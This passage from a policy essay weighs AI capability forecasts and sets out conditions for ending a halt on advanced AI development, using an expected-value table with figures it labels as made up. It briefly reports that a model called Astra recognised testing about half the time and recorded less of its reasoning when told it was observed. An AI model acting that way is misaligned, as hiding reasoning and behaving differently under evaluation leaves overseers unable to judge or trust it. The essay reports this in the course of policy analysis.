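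Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also presents evidence against the newest forecast. Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI does much worse on messy real work than on benchmarks. Between June and October, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than well-known forecasts predict. Naam had little data from Anthropic, which has published less. His estimate and METR's could both be correct, because METR's covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR says it might exaggerate the real improvement.

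Outsiders cannot settle the matter without the evidence that Anthropic withheld. The company's co-founder Sam McCandlish says in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* that publishing it "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". He agrees that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but finds it hard to say by how much. Newport dismisses AI that improves AI as a futurist's story. Even a modest speed-up makes it harder to dismiss, though it does not show that superintelligence will follow.

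In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks a plan is bad if it assumes there is more time than that, or if it fails should 2027 pass without superintelligence. If campaigners win a halt by warning of superintelligence in 2027 and it does not come, they may struggle to keep the halt in place. The agnostic version of the case, which also rests on the danger from weaker AI, would make a halt easier to defend, provided someone can show that this danger is large enough.

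### What would end the halt

A halt meant to prevent superintelligence can last until researchers know how to align it. That condition doesn't suit the strict version, because people would be waiting for the solution to a problem that may never arise. A halt based on the dangers of weaker AI needs to end when those dangers are under control, and someone has to define what counts as under control.

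The simplest condition is a list of jobs to finish. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, describes how OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. OpenAI used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests. But a developer can finish running its tests without showing that the model is safe. Astra could tell that it was being tested around half the time, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

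Conditions based on results would be harder to satisfy on paper alone. Governments might require that every seller of synthetic DNA screen every customer, or that each leading company catch an outside team posing as a rogue agent within a day. Such conditions are possible for the strict version because its dangers are fairly specific. Because nobody can recall open-weight models, conditions addressing their dangers would have to concern defences rather than the models themselves.

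The next generation of models may bring dangers that these defences do not cover, so Carlsmith advises against thinking in terms of a single pause after which the race resumes as before. He prefers a system in which developers must meet a safety standard at each new level of capability and officials can approve or forbid the next step. Within one country, a company could show its safety evidence to a neutral agency, much as aircraft makers do, without revealing its secrets to competitors.

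This is much harder between rival countries. If the United States had to convince an international body that its next model was safe, it might assume that some of the inspectors would pass its methods to China. But the inspectors could not judge the model properly without seeing those methods. So governments might agree to stop and then be unable to agree on how to start again, and a country that foresaw this might refuse to stop.

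Carlsmith also warns against waiting for a formal proof of safety or near-total agreement among experts, because each further year of delay does harm. By his reasoning, development should resume once another year would no longer lower the risk enough to justify the delay. If resuming development carried a one-time 8% risk of catastrophe, and each year of safety work halved that risk, the first year of a halt would lower it by 4 percentage points, the second by 2, the third by 1 and the fourth by half a point. These figures are made up, but they show how strongly the length of the halt depends on what people fear.

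| What people fear | Lives lost to each year of delay | Fall in risk needed to justify another year | When to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe that kills 100 million | 1 million | 1 percentage point | After two or three years |
| Extinction | 1 million | 0.0125 points | After nine years |
| Extinction, when AI would otherwise save nearly everyone who dies | 60 million | 0.75 points | After three years |

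All three halts end because safety research succeeds. If the research made no progress, another year of waiting would achieve nothing, and people would have to choose between accepting the 8% risk and never resuming. In the first row, accepting the risk would kill 8 million people on average, and better medicine would save that many in eight years.
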